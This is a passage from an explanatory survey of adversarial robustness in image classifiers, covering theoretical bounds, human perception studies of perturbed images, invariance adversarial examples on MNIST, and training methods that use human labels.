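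The general proof treats images as points in a network, with a link between any two that differ in a single value. Suppose a large share of a class lay more than about n links from its border. Every image within that many links of them would also belong to the class. But in such a network, adding all the points within about n links of a set makes the set many times larger, so the enlarged set would be bigger than the class that contains it, which is impossible. Dai and Gifford also show that a classifier much like the one that counts white pixels comes within a constant factor of the limit, so no universal limit can grow more slowly with n.

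For each norm, the result means the following.

- **ℓ0:** a number of changed values proportional to n is enough, out of a total proportional to n². As images get larger, this becomes a vanishing fraction of the picture.
- **ℓ1:** the limit is the same, because no value can change by more than 1.
- **ℓ2:** the limit grows with √n, while the typical distance between two random images grows with n. A second theorem, which takes account of the number of brightness levels, gives a tighter limit at ordinary image sizes.

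The exact formulas give limits that can be compared with the usual budgets. If each pixel has h values, then for any positive c, less than a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the images in such a class can resist every ℓ0 or ℓ1 change of size 2 + c√h·n. For a fraction of 1%, c is about 1.63. With 256 brightness levels, the corresponding ℓ2 limit is 3.26 + 2n√h/256. The table applies these formulas to colour images.

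| Image size | Total values | ℓ0 and ℓ1 limit | Usual ℓ1 budget | ℓ2 limit | Usual ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 92 | 12 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 633 | 40 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

All four budgets are below the limits, so the theorem doesn't show that any of them is too large. It does rule out robustness at much larger budgets for most images in a class.

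The theorem gives almost no information about ℓ∞, the norm that benchmarks use most. For large p, the limit is a fixed number raised to the power 1/p, which approaches 1 as p grows. A change of 1 takes a pixel from black to white, so changes of that size can obviously turn any image into any other.

### Do natural images behave like all possible images?

Dai and Gifford count every possible image equally when they write that most images in a class are near its border. The class "3" then contains every image that people would read as a 3, including faint 3s almost lost in static. There are far more ways to arrange static than to draw a clean digit, so barely readable images probably make up most of the class. Their claim could be true even if every 3 in MNIST were far from the border.

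The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an image just outside one class belongs to another. Dai and Gifford apply it to a person who looks at images on a monitor and gives each one a label or no label. If at least half of all possible images get no label, the theorem covers the labelled images taken together, and most of them are a small change away from having no label. This limits how far an image can change before it may become unreadable, but it doesn't limit ε*(x), which requires the changed image to show another class.

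Dai and Gifford's illustration fits ε*(x) better. They lay an easily recognisable line drawing of a parachute over a photograph. The drawing is small under ℓ0 and ℓ1 because it covers few pixels, though they note that a line drawing can be large under ℓ2.

Other theorems reach similar conclusions about data from a particular source, but they assume that each class is spread thinly over the space of possible images. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist when this assumption fails. Except in trivial cases, such as a constant classifier, robustness requires the data to be packed into a tiny part of the space. Suppose the region a classifier labels "ship" is a cube with sides of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions. The images at least 0.031 from every face form a smaller cube with sides of 0.938, which has about 10⁻⁸⁵ of the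 larger cube's volume. For the classifier to be robust on ships, nearly all of them must lie in that smaller cube.

Packing each class into a small region isn't enough to guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes could occupy the same region. Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if the regions are also well separated. Like Yang and colleagues' classifier, it extends each class's label to the surrounding space, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the original label. Pal and colleagues suggest that natural image classes are packed into small regions because people classify the images robustly. This is plausible, but it assumes that people are robust, so it can't also be evidence that people's labels stay the same within a perturbation budget.

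Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested the assumption about natural images directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). They reduced high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixel values but not the content. The share of pixel space that each class occupied shrank exponentially as resolution rose. The theorems that predict unavoidable adversarial examples therefore become uninformative for these photographs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), which estimated how spread out real datasets are, had already concluded that this kind of geometry is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable.

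Yet Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues needed steadily less distortion to fool the networks they attacked at a given success rate as image resolution increased. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. A person has no obvious reason to find a photograph of a dog more ambiguous when it is sharper, so the extra failures are probably real mistakes by the networks.

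## What do people see in images changed within the bound?

Distances between labelled images cannot show what a person would call an image that lies between them, so researchers have shown altered images to people. Papers often defend a bound by calling the changes within it "imperceptible", but that word conflates three questions: whether people can tell that an image was altered, whether they name a different class after a glimpse, and whether they still do when they can look for as long as they like.

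Only the answers people give with time to look bear directly on the label-preservation assumption, because the oracle is people's agreed judgement, not their first impression. Whether people notice a change is a separate matter from which label they give. A viewer can see heavy static over a photograph and still recognise the dog. A change of class can also go unnoticed. If an attacker closes the two gaps on the left of a 3, it becomes an ordinary-looking 8, and someone who never saw the original has no reason to suspect a change. Failing to notice a change guarantees the same label only if the viewer compares both pictures and cannot tell them apart.

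### Telling that a picture has been altered

Zhao and colleagues ran a small two-part human study of whether people could detect the image changes made by their attacks on vision-language models. In one part, people sorted 50 pictures, half of them altered, into "perturbed" and "clean", knowing that some had been altered. They missed most of the altered pictures, spotting 42% at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They also wrongly flagged 2% of the clean pictures in the test at 16/255 and about 7% in the test at 8/255.

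In the other part, ten people each looked at 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. The researchers told them that half the pictures were altered, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because each person had to pick half the pictures, the average had to be 50%, so these figures only rank the attacks, but they show how much visibility can vary at the same ε. The average size of the changes doesn't explain the ranking either, because the attack with 54% made slightly larger changes, under both ℓ1 and ℓ2, than the attack with 84%.

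People were not asked in either part of the study what the pictures showed, so the results cannot establish whether they could see any trace of the picture the model was meant to describe.

### Images built to mislead people

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to name what they saw in pictures. They ran three online studies, one each for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each participant labelled 25 pictures, choosing from ten labels, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Participants took about six minutes on average, enough time to look at each picture.

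In each study, one group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw adversarial examples meant to mislead only the model, and a third saw pictures meant to mislead both people and the model. The changes to the second and third groups' pictures were about the same size. The models attacked were Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

For the ℓ0 study, a member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor. This person could see the model's answer and tried to change as few pixels as possible, changing 4.5% on average, or about 35 of the 784. Participants gave the original label for 95% of the unaltered digits, 97% of the digits from an ordinary attack that had changed slightly more pixels, and 3% of the hand-edited digits. The majority vote did not match the original label for any of the hand-edited digits.

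Participants' average confidence was 4.19 for the hand-edited digits and 4.47 for the unaltered ones. They were hardly guessing, so most of them must have seen a digit other than the original. (Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits had the same effect.) A classifier that agreed with these participants would fail the original-label test on nearly every edited digit.

The CIFAR-10 results need more careful reading because Sharif and colleagues allowed ℓ2 changes of size 6, twelve times the usual budget of 0.5. A change that large, spread evenly, shifts each pixel value by about 28 brightness steps. The researchers chose the size by trial because they found no published limit below which ℓ2 changes are imperceptible. Participants were right about 93% of the unaltered pictures, 89% of the ordinary adversarial examples and 57% of the pictures built to mislead them.

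Both attacks used changes of exactly the same ℓ2 size but started from different pictures. The researchers used SSIM, a standard score of how alike two pictures look, to choose one starting picture with high similarity to the original and one with low similarity. The drop from 89% to 57% therefore comes from the pattern of the changes, not their size.

Under ℓ∞, with a limit of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, the figures were 91%, 79% and 36%. Sharif and colleagues took this limit from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, even though that paper uses a different pixel scale.

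Participants' confidence when labeling the misleading CIFAR-10 pictures was about 3, compared with more than 4.3 for the unaltered ones. They could not answer "none of these", so anyone who couldn't make out a picture had to guess. Many of the wrong answers may therefore be guesses about unclear pictures rather than signs that, for example, a ship now looked like a dog. Sharif and colleagues did not separate these cases.

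Sharif and colleagues claim that the bounds they tested allow images that mislead people, whether or not a particular attack produces them. This is enough to refute the assumption that the true class stays the same within bounds of those sizes. They acknowledge that their results do not show that published adversarial examples are perceptible, and that smaller bounds might not allow images that mislead people.

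### Mistakes after a glimpse

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks designed for networks would also mislead people who had little time to look. They altered ImageNet photographs so that ten networks would mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake or broccoli for cabbage, or vice versa. To match human vision more closely, they gave the networks a first layer that blurred the outer parts of each picture, as the eye does. The ℓ∞ bound was 32/255, eight times the usual bound for ImageNet. They wanted the changes to be visible to people without altering the true class.

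Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second. Ten high-contrast patterns followed, and the viewer pressed one of two buttons. At this speed, viewers made some mistakes even on unaltered pictures, which made small effects measurable.

To test whether people made more mistakes on altered pictures only because noise makes pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its picture. The flipped perturbation has the same size under every norm but no longer lines up with the features it was designed to alter. It changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

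*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect as an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. Its first experiment appears to be the one already described, since the design and the numbers of participants match.

Elsayed and colleagues judged hurried viewers' answers against what unhurried viewers saw, so a person could be wrong even if people's judgement defines the true class. They were confident that the true class had not changed because people with no time limit generally still saw the original class, and they invited readers to check this from the printed examples.

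A later test mostly supports them. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs in images changed within the same bound. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped perturbation. Most of the images had kept their class, but the difference remained. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that some perturbations may have covered the parts of the image that distinguish a cat from a dog.

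Some pictures are also much closer to another class before any attack. Elsayed and colleagues show a photograph, not used in their experiment, of a cat that already looked rather like a dog. After an attack, they thought it looked more like a dog even on long inspection, and they could see the shift at a budget as small as 8/255. This is their impression of one hand-picked photograph, but we would expect such cases if the distance needed to change the class varies between pictures.

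Elsayed and colleagues also asked people to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might alter a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and then ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the target class more than half the time. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in slow ones.

Experiments with so few possible answers can exaggerate how far people and networks agree. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. It fell almost to chance once they controlled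 for which images and possible answers were used. They suspected that participants made educated guesses from superficial features, such as a colour that suited only one of the options. Many of the images in this dispute were not small changes to photographs, but participants could guess in the same way in any experiment that offers only a few answers.

### Small biases with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues' main experiments make that kind of guess much harder. They showed viewers two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as the viewers wanted. In the most telling experiment, one version of an omelette, for example, might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Viewers were asked which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. They could not rely on the photograph's colours or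 subject, since both versions shared them. Always choosing the more distorted picture would not work either, because the right choice depended on the question.

With budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, people were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that the networks favoured. This bias grew with ε and averaged between 5 and 7 percentage points over all budgets. About 390 people took part, so even the smallest effects were statistically reliable. At 2/255, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to make the images made the predicted choice on 85.3% of trials.

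Suppose that a perturbation either determines a choice or leaves it to a coin toss. A rate of 52% then means that it determined 4% of the human choices, and a rate of 85.3% means that it determined about 71% of the network's. Inattention lowers the human rate somewhat, as Veerabadran and colleagues note, but a gap this large must mostly reflect a difference in how people and networks respond to the pictures.

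These results do not mean that the pictures had changed class. A person can find one photograph of an omelette slightly more cat-like than another and still be certain that both show omelettes. When participants named single altered pictures, they made few errors even at 16/255. The usual bounds of 4/255 and 8/255 are smaller, so the original labels were probably still correct in these experiments. But these pictures came from attacks on particular networks, and an attack on a different kind of network can affect people very differently.

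### Attacks on robust models affect people more

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations made by attacking an ordinary network with those made by attacking adversarially trained versions of it. They trained three such versions, with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The photographs came from nine ImageNet classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

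They ran both untargeted and targeted attacks on each photograph, using projected gradient descent. In a targeted attack, the target class might be "bird" for a photograph of a dog. They mostly used ℓ2 budgets up to 30.

They showed the resulting pictures to 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern before or after it. The viewer then chose one of nine buttons, which changed places on every trial, with no time limit. To correct for careless answers, they mixed in pictures of a blue circle or triangle and measured how often each person got these wrong.

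Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers at any budget in this range. Those from the network trained at a budget of 3 affected them far more, and at a budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original class. When the search aimed at a chosen class, people named that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing.

This second figure matters more for whether the true class changed. Ruined pictures could also produce a disruption rate of 90%, because people who recognise nothing still have to press a button. But those people would not choose the attacker's target most often, both when it was "bird" and when it was "crab".

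Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending each photograph with a random picture of the target class, keeping the change within the same bound of 30 units. People's answers stayed at the same level as for unaltered pictures, so the effect depends on the direction of the change and not just its size. The starting picture didn't matter much either. With assorted photographs from the internet and social media, changes aimed at a chosen class succeeded 55% of the time.

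They call these nearby pictures "wormholes" between categories. A budget of 30 is small compared with 130, the typical ℓ2 distance between two ImageNet photographs, and random noise of this size doesn't affect people's answers. But it is ten times both the budget used to train the network and the usual ℓ2 budget in robustness research on ImageNet. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values, a budget of 30 changes each by about 20 brightness steps, compared with about two for a budget of 3. Tramèr and colleagues needed a budget of only 19 to paint a pineapple over a goldfinch. The experiment is therefore no evidence that people lose the original class at a budget of 3.

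It does, however, weaken a common reason for confidence in the label, which is that people ignore the faint patterns that attacks on ordinary networks produce. The contrast between Gaziv and colleagues' networks shows why people might not ignore other changes of the same size. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on brittle features that people ignore, so an attacker probably has to change something closer to what a person would use, such as the outline of a beak.

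The gap in sensitivity between the model and human viewers therefore narrows. For the network trained at a budget of 3, a perturbation had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as the model. The comparison used a second network trained in the same way, because no one can run an attack directly on a human brain. For the ordinary network, people barely responded to changes many times larger than those that misled the model. So at the same budget, the original label is more reliable for attacks on weak models than for attacks on strong ones, although benchmarks are meant to compare strong models.

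Adversarial training with a larger budget did not always make a network's mistakes more human-like. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 were more effective on people than those from the network trained at 1. They also disrupted people's answers more at a given perturbation budget than those from the network trained at 10, though perturbations from that network were also good at inducing a chosen class.

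The same laboratory has since used such perturbations to help people classify images. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) changed animal photographs so that an adversarially trained network would give the correct class a higher score. People became more accurate at naming the animals, and the benefit grew with the ℓ2 budget. Standard image enhancement produced no such gain, though it changed the pictures more. In a related task with four kinds of moth, perturbations with a budget of 8 enlarged the wing spots that distinguish one kind. These results fit the idea that attacks on robust networks change features that people also use, and they are hard to explain if the perturbations only damage pictures.

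Sharif and colleagues' ℓ∞ study may contain another sign of this. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, adjusting an ordinary attack at every step to keep the picture looking like the original. Human accuracy still fell from 91% to 79%. They did not include a network without adversarial training for comparison, so the size of the changes could also explain the drop.

It is less clear whether Gaziv and colleagues' pictures changed class according to the oracle. The effect on people was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it is not just a slip caused by an extremely brief view. But even 800 milliseconds is too short to study a picture at leisure. Some pictures had only two viewers, which is too few to establish an agreed judgement. An average of 60% could also come from a mix of pictures that nearly everyone saw as the target class and pictures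 that hardly anyone did.

Elsayed and colleagues wrote that anyone hoping to fool people with unlimited time would need a better source of truth than human labels. Benchmarks have no such source, so if such people agreed that an altered image of a dog showed a bird, it would show a bird by the benchmarks' own standard.

The table compares the main results. It has no entry for studies in which people name, without time pressure, images made by attacking a robust model at 8/255 or less. This case matters most for the usual ℓ∞ benchmarks.

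| Study | Budget | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | ℓ∞, 16/255 | Decide whether a picture was altered | Spotted 42% of altered pictures |
| Zhao and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Decide whether a picture was altered | Spotted 27.4% of altered pictures |
| Sharif and colleagues | ℓ0, about 4.5% of pixels | Name a digit edited to mislead people | 3% correct (95% if unaltered) |
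| Sharif and colleagues | ℓ2, 6 on CIFAR-10 | Name an object altered to mislead people | 57% correct (93% if unaltered) |
| Sharif and colleagues | ℓ∞, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 | Name an object altered to mislead people | 36% correct (91% if unaltered) |
| Elsayed and colleagues | ℓ∞, 32/255 | Choose between two classes after 63 or 71 ms | Errors 4 to 9 points above the flipped control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | ℓ∞, 32/255 | Tell cats from dogs with unlimited time | 13.5% errors (8.9% with the flipped control) |
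| Veerabadran and colleagues | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Pick which of two versions looks more like a given class, with unlimited time | 52% chose as predicted (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | ℓ2, 30, ordinary network | Name one of nine classes after 200 ms | Almost no effect |
| Gaziv and colleagues | ℓ2, 30, robust network | Name one of nine classes after 200 ms | About 90% of answers left the original class |
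| Gaziv and colleagues | ℓ2, 30, robust network, chosen class | Name one of nine classes after 200 ms | 60% named the chosen class (chance about 11%) |

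## Can a model be robust to changes that it ought to notice?

Most people who saw Sharif and colleagues' hand-edited digits read them as new digits, so a classifier that kept the old label would be wrong. The usual robustness test would still count its answer as a success. Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance adversarial example. For a correctly classified image x and a budget ε, it is an image x* with three properties:

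- f(x*) = f(x), so the prediction stays the same.
- O(x*) is a class other than O(x), so the true class changes.
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change is within the budget.

The idea of invariance adversarial examples comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which set no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added the limit because the attack is trivial without it. If a classifier labels one 8 in the test set as a 3, that 8 would be an invariance adversarial example for every 3 the classifier labels correctly. An altered 8 that the classifier labels as a 3 could also be both kinds of adversarial example, a sensitivity one if the attacker started from an ordinary 8 and an invariance one if the attacker started from a 3.

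A classifier that gives every image the same label has no sensitivity adversarial examples but many invariance ones. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of Tramèr and colleagues' work, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) show that a nearly perfect classifier can have both kinds. In their example, each input is a point in 500 dimensions, at distance 1 from the origin if it belongs to the "inner" class and 1.3 if it belongs to the "outer" class. The classifier compares a point's distance with a threshold between 1 and 1.3, but it ignores ten of the 500 coordinates when calculating that distance. Ten coordinates usually contribute little to the distance, so the classifier's accuracy on test data is close to 100%.

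An attacker can take an inner point and enlarge only the ten omitted numbers until the true distance is 1.3. The point is now "outer", but the distance the classifier calculates hasn't changed. From an outer point, the attacker can shrink the other 490 numbers and enlarge the ten so that the true distance stays at 1.3. The classifier then wrongly answers "inner". Neither attack works from the other starting point, because the calculated distance of an inner point never exceeds 1. An evaluator who ran only sensitivity attacks would therefore find no fault at any inner point.

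### Why one budget can be both too small and too large

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the norm and the oracle. They call a measure of distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images of the same class are closer to x than any image of another class. The ℓp norms are not aligned with the oracle for pictures. Shifting a handwritten 3 slightly sideways changes many pixels, while Tramèr and colleagues turned one 3 into a 5 by changing only 20.

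Suppose the shift changes 150 pixels. An ℓ0 budget of 15 excludes both the 5 and the shifted 3, so a model can meet the training goal and still misread the shifted 3. A budget of 150 includes both, so a model that meets the goal must label the 5 as a 3. A budget of 50 includes the 5 but not the shifted 3, so a model that meets the goal must mislabel the 5 and can still misread the shifted 3.

A budget below the class-changing distance ε*(x) leaves the model unprotected against some harmless changes, and a larger budget requires it to ignore a real change of class. With the smaller budget, the model might still read the shifted 3 correctly, for example because its training data included shifted digits, but with the larger one, any model that meets the robustness goal at x must make a mistake. An aligned measure would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is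 as hard as solving the classification task.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models had become strongly robust to ℓp changes. Many researchers thought the problem of classifying its digits robustly was nearly solved.

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple way to get a high robustness score on MNIST. The pixels are almost all close to 0 or 1, so a classifier can first round each one to black or white and lose little accuracy. Rounding removes most changes smaller than 0.5 before the image reaches the network. But if an attacker turns a 1 into a 4 by adding the missing strokes in grey, with a pixel value of 0.45, a person can read the 4, while rounding erases the new strokes and the network still receives a 1.

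The attack on real models looks for the smallest change to a digit that would make people assign it a new class. It doesn't use the models, so the same images can test every model. The ℓ0 version has five steps.

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training digits with other labels, leaving out the least typical 20%.
2. Rotate, shift, slant and resize these digits by limited amounts that should not change their class. Rotations go up to 20 degrees and shifts up to six pixels. Choose the resulting image that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels.
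3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5.
4. Group the marked pixels into regions, and copy every possible combination of regions onto the 8. Three regions give eight candidates.
5. Use a generative model of digits to score how plausible each candidate is as a member of the new class, and select one on that basis.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate an example in which the nearest digit is a 3, and changing only one of the three regions is enough to turn the 8 into a 3. Another candidate also becomes a 3 but has extra pixels at the bottom. Removing unneeded regions halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful examples changed a mean of 25.9 pixels, about 3% of the image.

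The ℓ∞ version is simpler. The program aligns a digit from a chosen class with the starting image, such as a 7 or a 4 with a 1, and moves each pixel of the starting image towards that digit by at most ε. Raising ε from 0.3 to 0.4 halves the difference in brightness between an unwanted white stroke from the original digit and a new stroke, from 0.4 to 0.2.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty evaluators then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Those who saw each unaltered digit were unanimous on 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of evaluators agreed on a label other than the original.

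| Attack | Digits that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% may be slightly too high for the 70% standard. Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new agreed label, 34 with the old one and 18 with no agreement, which adds up to 107 instead of 100. The text of Jacobsen and colleagues' paper gives 48 for the first group, which would make the total 100. It also gives 14 instead of 21 for the automated attack at ℓ∞ 0.3. The higher figures may count every image whose most common label changed, which is the looser standard both papers use to select images for testing models.

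The hand-made results suggest that 0.3 and 0.4 are very different budgets. At 0.3, a person trying to change the digit succeeded only about a quarter of the time, barely more often than the program. At 0.4, editing by hand succeeded on nearly nine digits in ten. Both figures are lower limits on the share of digits that a change within the budget could turn into another digit, because a more skilful editor might succeed where this one failed.

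### Do robust models miss more of these changes?

Tramèr and colleagues tested six models on the automated examples that people labeled differently from the originals. They counted a model as correct if it gave the new label. The table compares accuracy on these new labels with the usual robust accuracy, which is measured against the original labels.

| Model | Original-label robust accuracy, 0.3 | Match with new human label, 0.3 | Original-label robust accuracy, 0.4 | Match with new human label, 0.4 |
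|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 2 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

ABS, Binary-ABS and ℓ0 Sparse are defences from earlier papers. Binary-ABS first reduces each pixel to black or white. All six models matched the human label on 99% of unaltered digits. The two that scored highest on the original labels at 0.3 missed every change of class at that setting. The undefended model, which had no robustness in the usual sense, did best in both human-label columns. Under ℓ0, it matched the new label on 80% of the examples, compared with 27% to 58% for the other models.

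The scores are higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because models detect larger changes more easily. An invariance attack, which changes the true class, is therefore stronger when its perturbation is smaller, as is a sensitivity attack.

This comparison has some weaknesses. The scores at 0.3 appear to come from only 21 images, so 33% means seven images. The relation is also not strict, since the ℓ2 model had almost no ℓ∞ robustness but still missed nearly every change. In Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier version, the undefended model matched none of the ℓ∞ examples either, so the gap between an undefended model and a robust one at 0.3 could depend on details of the test.

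A second experiment gives better evidence because it varies only the training budget. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that larger budgets made the networks agree less often with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained with budgets as small as 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended one. This doesn't follow from the misalignment argument, since few digits should change class within 0.1.

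The harm also extends to larger perturbations than the benefit does. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet it was worse than an undefended network at detecting changes of class at 0.3 and above.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues found the same effect with their own network in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). Adversarial training with a bound of 0.3 raised the network's robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on digits with a changed class from 80.0% to 57.9%. This supports the earlier result about the training method, but doesn't show that it holds for a wider range of images, because they used the test digits that Tramèr and colleagues had made.

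### A correct proof and a wrong answer

The clearest case is the MNIST model certified robust on 87% of test digits at ε = 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of their automated examples at that budget, including those that people still saw as the original digit. Its prediction matched the original label on 96 and the human label on only 63 (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made digits, it matched people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

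The proof establishes only that the model predicts the original label throughout each certified ball, so these results don't contradict it. Matching the original label on 96 of 100 altered digits is what one would expect from a model with such a certificate. But calling all those answers correct is a mistake, because it assumes that the alterations never changed the true class.

If the true class changes within the certified radius, the certificate guarantees an error, because the model must keep the old label. A larger certified radius is therefore an improvement only up to ε*(x), the distance from x to the nearest input with a different true class. Beyond that distance, the certificate proves that the model has an invariance adversarial example, which is an input whose true class has changed while the model's prediction has not.

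### Why such models score well on new digits

The certified model misses real changes of class, yet it does not do badly on ordinary test data. Its certificate covers digits that were not in its training data, so the model must rely on some feature of the pictures that predicts the original label and remains after any change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature.

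An artificial task illustrates this. Each input is a list of numbers, and its true class is positive or negative. The first number is +0.5 for positive inputs and −0.5 for negative ones, and the oracle uses only its sign. The second number is always +1 or −1 and barely relates to the class in the world at large. Its sign matches the class 50.5% of the time with the paper's example setting.

The training and test data come from a cleaned-up collection. Whoever compiled it left out unusual inputs, so features that vary a great deal in the world vary much less in the data. The second number now matches the class far more often, about 95.5% of the time in the version used here. The table compares a classifier that uses only the first number with one that uses only the second. (It leaves out the small share of wrong labels that the full example includes.)

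| Classifier uses | Ordinary accuracy | Original-label, ε = 0.4 | Original-label, ε = 0.99 | Oracle, ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Second number | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0% |

With ε = 0.4, an attacker can't change the sign of either number, and the classifier that uses the first number scores higher. With ε = 0.99, the attacker can turn +0.5 into −0.49 but still can't turn +1 into a negative number. The first classifier then fails the original-label test on every input, although its answers always agree with the oracle. The second still scores 95.5%, but it doesn't use the number that determines the class. An attacker can therefore make it disagree with the oracle on any input, by changing the sign of the first number if the classifier was right and leaving the input alone if it was already wrong.

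So training at the larger budget selects the wrong classifier, and a test set from the same collection can't reveal the mistake. The full example also contains many faint, noisy numbers like those in Tsipras and colleagues' model, so the same data can produce either a classifier that is too sensitive or one that isn't sensitive enough.

For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as a possible feature of this kind. An 8 takes a lot of ink, so when digits have a standard size and position, a high count is a fairly good sign of an 8. Changes of 0.4 hardly affect the count because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. If the digits varied widely in size and thickness, the count would be a poor sign of an 8, since a small, thin 8 uses less ink than a large, bold 1. The example is plausible, but Tramèr and colleagues do not show that the certified model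 uses this feature.

### Training a model to notice

If cleaned data make misleading features look reliable, adding variety back should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts each digit slightly, then adds an ℓ∞-bounded change. The small rotations and shifts don't change the digit's class, but they make features such as a stroke's exact position less useful for classifying it.

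The networks trained this way agreed with people more often on the digits altered within 0.4. Training a network to high robust accuracy under the combined attack also became harder as the budget grew, as expected if high scores at large budgets had depended on ignoring real changes. But the added variety only partly fixed the problem, because the networks trained at large budgets still did worse on the altered digits than an undefended network.

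Rauter and colleagues tried a more direct approach. They used Tramèr and colleagues' program to make 500 altered digits, asked ten people to label them, and added them to adversarial training with each digit's most common label. The table shows the results.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Sensitivity attack, 0.3 | Digits with a new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
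| Adversarial, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Compared with adversarial training alone, training on both kinds of example gained 13 points on digits whose true class had changed and lost about ten points under the sensitivity attack. Rauter and colleagues calculate that the network trained on both is best if between 43% and 90% of attacks are invariance attacks.

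The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues replaced them with the labels of the starting images, the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. The mixed training was unstable, and at one point the network reached 87% and 76% on the two attacks, then got worse. These figures are imprecise because there were only 100 test images of each kind, but they are a promising sign that a network can do better on both attacks.

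Buying human labels for every training step would be impractical on larger datasets. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) use substitutes for the oracle on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. They show an image of a frog that, when altered within that budget, looks partly like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training would still train the model to label it "frog". Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, assumes that changes up to 12/255 leave the true class unchanged. For larger changes, it alternates between two kinds of training step.

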